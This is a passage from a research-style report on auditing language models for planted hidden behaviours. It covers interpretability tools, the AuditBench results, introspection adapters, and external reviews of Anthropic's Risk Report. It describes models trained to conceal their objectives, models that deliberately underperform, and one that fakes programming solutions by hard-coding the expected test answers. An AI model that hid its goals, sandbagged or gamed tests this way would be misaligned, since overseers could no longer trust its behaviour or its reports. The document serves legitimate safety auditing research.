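and the only D that satisfies this is zero. For example, let D be the column (1, 0) and h be (1, 2), so the contribution is 1. A quarter turn changes h to (2, −1) and the contribution to 2. Training on transformed copies might therefore produce an adapter that works in several coordinate systems, but no useful fixed adapter can have the same effect in all of them. Canonicalizing or matching the model before adding the adapter avoids the problem.

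Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, also take vectors in the model's own coordinates as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them with reinforcement learning, so re-fitting one on a delivered model takes far more compute than re-fitting a probe. If a reference model exists, an auditor would do better to map the delivered model's activations to the original coordinates and reuse the autoencoder.

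| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training on transformed copies | Tested on small image networks, with partial success |
| Architecture that ignores every known symmetry | Tested on small image networks; no predictions changed |
| Scores built from lengths and dot products of activations | Karasan tested them on five small language models; rotation had almost no effect |
| Transforming an adapter to match a relabeled model | Sweeney tested it on two small language models; nearly all accuracy returned |
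| Complete canonical form for a language model | Proposed, with tests of some parts |
| Introspection adapter trained on transformed copies | Proposed |

### What auditing exercises show

A tool can pass invariance tests without being able to find anything. To test whether it can, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it with the tool, without telling them what the behaviour is.

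In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with a second 2025 exercise, in which querying alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Both results support giving auditors more access, but the first involved only one model and does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

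AuditBench covers more models but replaces the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could write system prompts, hold long conversations with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of tool and model. A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, so the success rates are a poor measure of false alarms.

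AuditBench's overall averages combine models with very different success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The success rate averaged across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker training. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

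White-box tools clearly helped only in the easiest group. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models taught from documents and 3.8 points for models taught from conversations. An auditor should test a tool on models that differ in how they acquired their behaviour and how they learned to conceal it, because testing only on the easiest group would make interpretability tools look more useful than they are.

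Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The auditor therefore has to test the tool together with whoever will interpret it.

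Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, to refine their tool designs, but their reported averages include all 56 models. An auditor who wants an error rate for new behaviours should report results only for models that were not used to design the tool.

There is some evidence that newer white-box tools do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. None of these exercises tested the effect of changing a model's coordinates. AuditBench used SAEs from a separate release for the Llama base model, and they worked on the fine-tuned models only because those models shared the base model's coordinates.

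### An adapter that reports behaviours the model lacks

Clean controls are especially important for tools that answer in words. In experiments presented in August 2026, researchers tested the released introspection adapters on Llama 3.3 70B. When they began the model's answer with misleading words, the adapter's rate of correct reports fell sharply. Even a neutral opening produced a false report of planted behaviour from the base model, which has none.

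The base model also produced such false claims without the adapter, so the adapter is not their only cause. An auditor should therefore put the same questions to a clean model, with the same opening words. If the clean model's answers describe a behaviour about as often as the audited model's do, the audited model's answers are not evidence that the behaviour exists.

The researchers also steered the models with vectors for character roles, which other researchers had calculated from ordinary role-playing prompts. Some of these vectors, including one for a spy, matched the adapter at getting models to name their planted behaviours. This could help when somebody has changed the weights, because an auditor can recalculate a role vector on the delivered model without training hundreds of fine-tunes. But the study was small, and the adapter may still be more precise on harder cases such as AuditBench's.

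### What developers and evaluators do now

Changes of coordinates are not yet the main concern in audits of leading models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument includes separate claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

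Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

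The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not have carried out the steps that require weights or a running model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The review is best read as a check of Anthropic's reasoning, not as an independent measurement of the models.

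METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Wider access let METR question a specific claim, though readers cannot check all of the evidence.

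On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating a model's activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This unreliability has little to do with changed coordinates, because Anthropic controls its weights and can re-fit a tool at any time. An outside auditor working on someone else's checkpoint has the same problem and must also deal with changed coordinates.

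The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. An audit report should therefore give an error rate for each tool it relies on, measured on models like the one being audited.

### Access to weights and training records

An auditor's ability to follow the protocol depends largely on what the developer agrees to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. This comes close to step 2, because an evaluator who can follow a training run does not have to rely on the developer's later account of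 it. The commitment does not specify whether the access includes weights, activations or saved checkpoints.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, Amodei's example of such an evaluator, has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point matters most for this kind of audit, because an evaluator who can lose access at any time may be unable to recheck a reading on the same weights. Keeping the hashed file with a third party, under terms that neither side can change alone, would reduce that problem.

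Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured claims that anyone can cleanly check. She is right about the final judgement on a model's safety. But access agreements can start with smaller claims that are already checkable, including which file the auditor examined and how often a tool raised an alarm on clean models.

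The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. A hospital or a private auditor acting on its own behalf does not have these powers under the Act.

Such buyers have to rely on their contracts. The clinic that orders a fine-tuned model for patient intake could require the supplier to name a public base model and deliver the fine-tuning as a LoRA adapter, which leaves little room for a change of coordinates. It could also require the training data, with a hash of every file. A supplier that wants to protect its data might let an independent auditor examine the data instead. The contract should then allow the auditor to say whether the supplier had anything removed from the audit report,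 and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR had both rights in its November review of Anthropic.
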